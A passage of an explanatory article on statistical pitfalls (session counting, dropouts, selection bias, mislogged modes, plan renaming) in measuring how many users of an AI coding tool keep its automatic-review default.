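Counting sessions instead of people gives heavy users too much weight, an easy mistake because software logs sessions. Anthropic's sample of about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, so some people appear in it more than once.

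Leaving out people who quit can hide the effect of an annoying default. Suppose 1,600 new users start in manual approval, 600 quit the product within 3 months, and 500 of the remaining 1,000 still use that mode. The share who kept the default is 50% of current users but only 31% of everyone who started. If fewer people quit under automatic review, comparing only current users would make the two defaults look more alike than they are. The company should publish both percentages for each group.

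Users who had already pinned a mode before August are a poor guide to everyone else, because they cared enough to change a setting. If 90% of people who had pinned Manual stayed there, we could not infer from that how newcomers who start in auto mode would behave. The answers to the one-time question about switching have the same limitation, because only people with another saved default received it.

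The recorded mode can also differ from what the user chose:

| What happened | What the log may show | What the user decided |
|---|---|---|
| She switches to manual approval at the start of every session | Sessions that start in auto mode | To reject the default |
| The reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session | Manual approval | Nothing |
| Her model doesn't support auto mode | Manual approval | Nothing |
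| She opens her first session after installing the program | Manual approval, in some versions | Nothing |

The error in the first row is likely to be common because the keystroke changes only the current session. Mint reported that users could change their default back with it, but they have to save a setting to do so. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists the problem behind the last row as fixed in version 2.1.251, although the September documentation still described cases in which a first session could start in Manual. An analyst can avoid most of these errors by recording why each session was in its mode and excluding the first session after installation.

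Comparisons over a year also have to allow for changes in plan names and in the mix of users. On 30 October Anthropic renamed its larger Max plan Ultra, so a count by plan name would show many people leaving Max overnight. A gradual change in the mix of users is harder to spot. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups in Anthropic's study of coding sessions. If 20% of users are office workers, the estimates above imply that 73% of all users keep automatic review after 3 months. If half are, the figure rises to about 78%, even though neither group has become more likely to keep the default.
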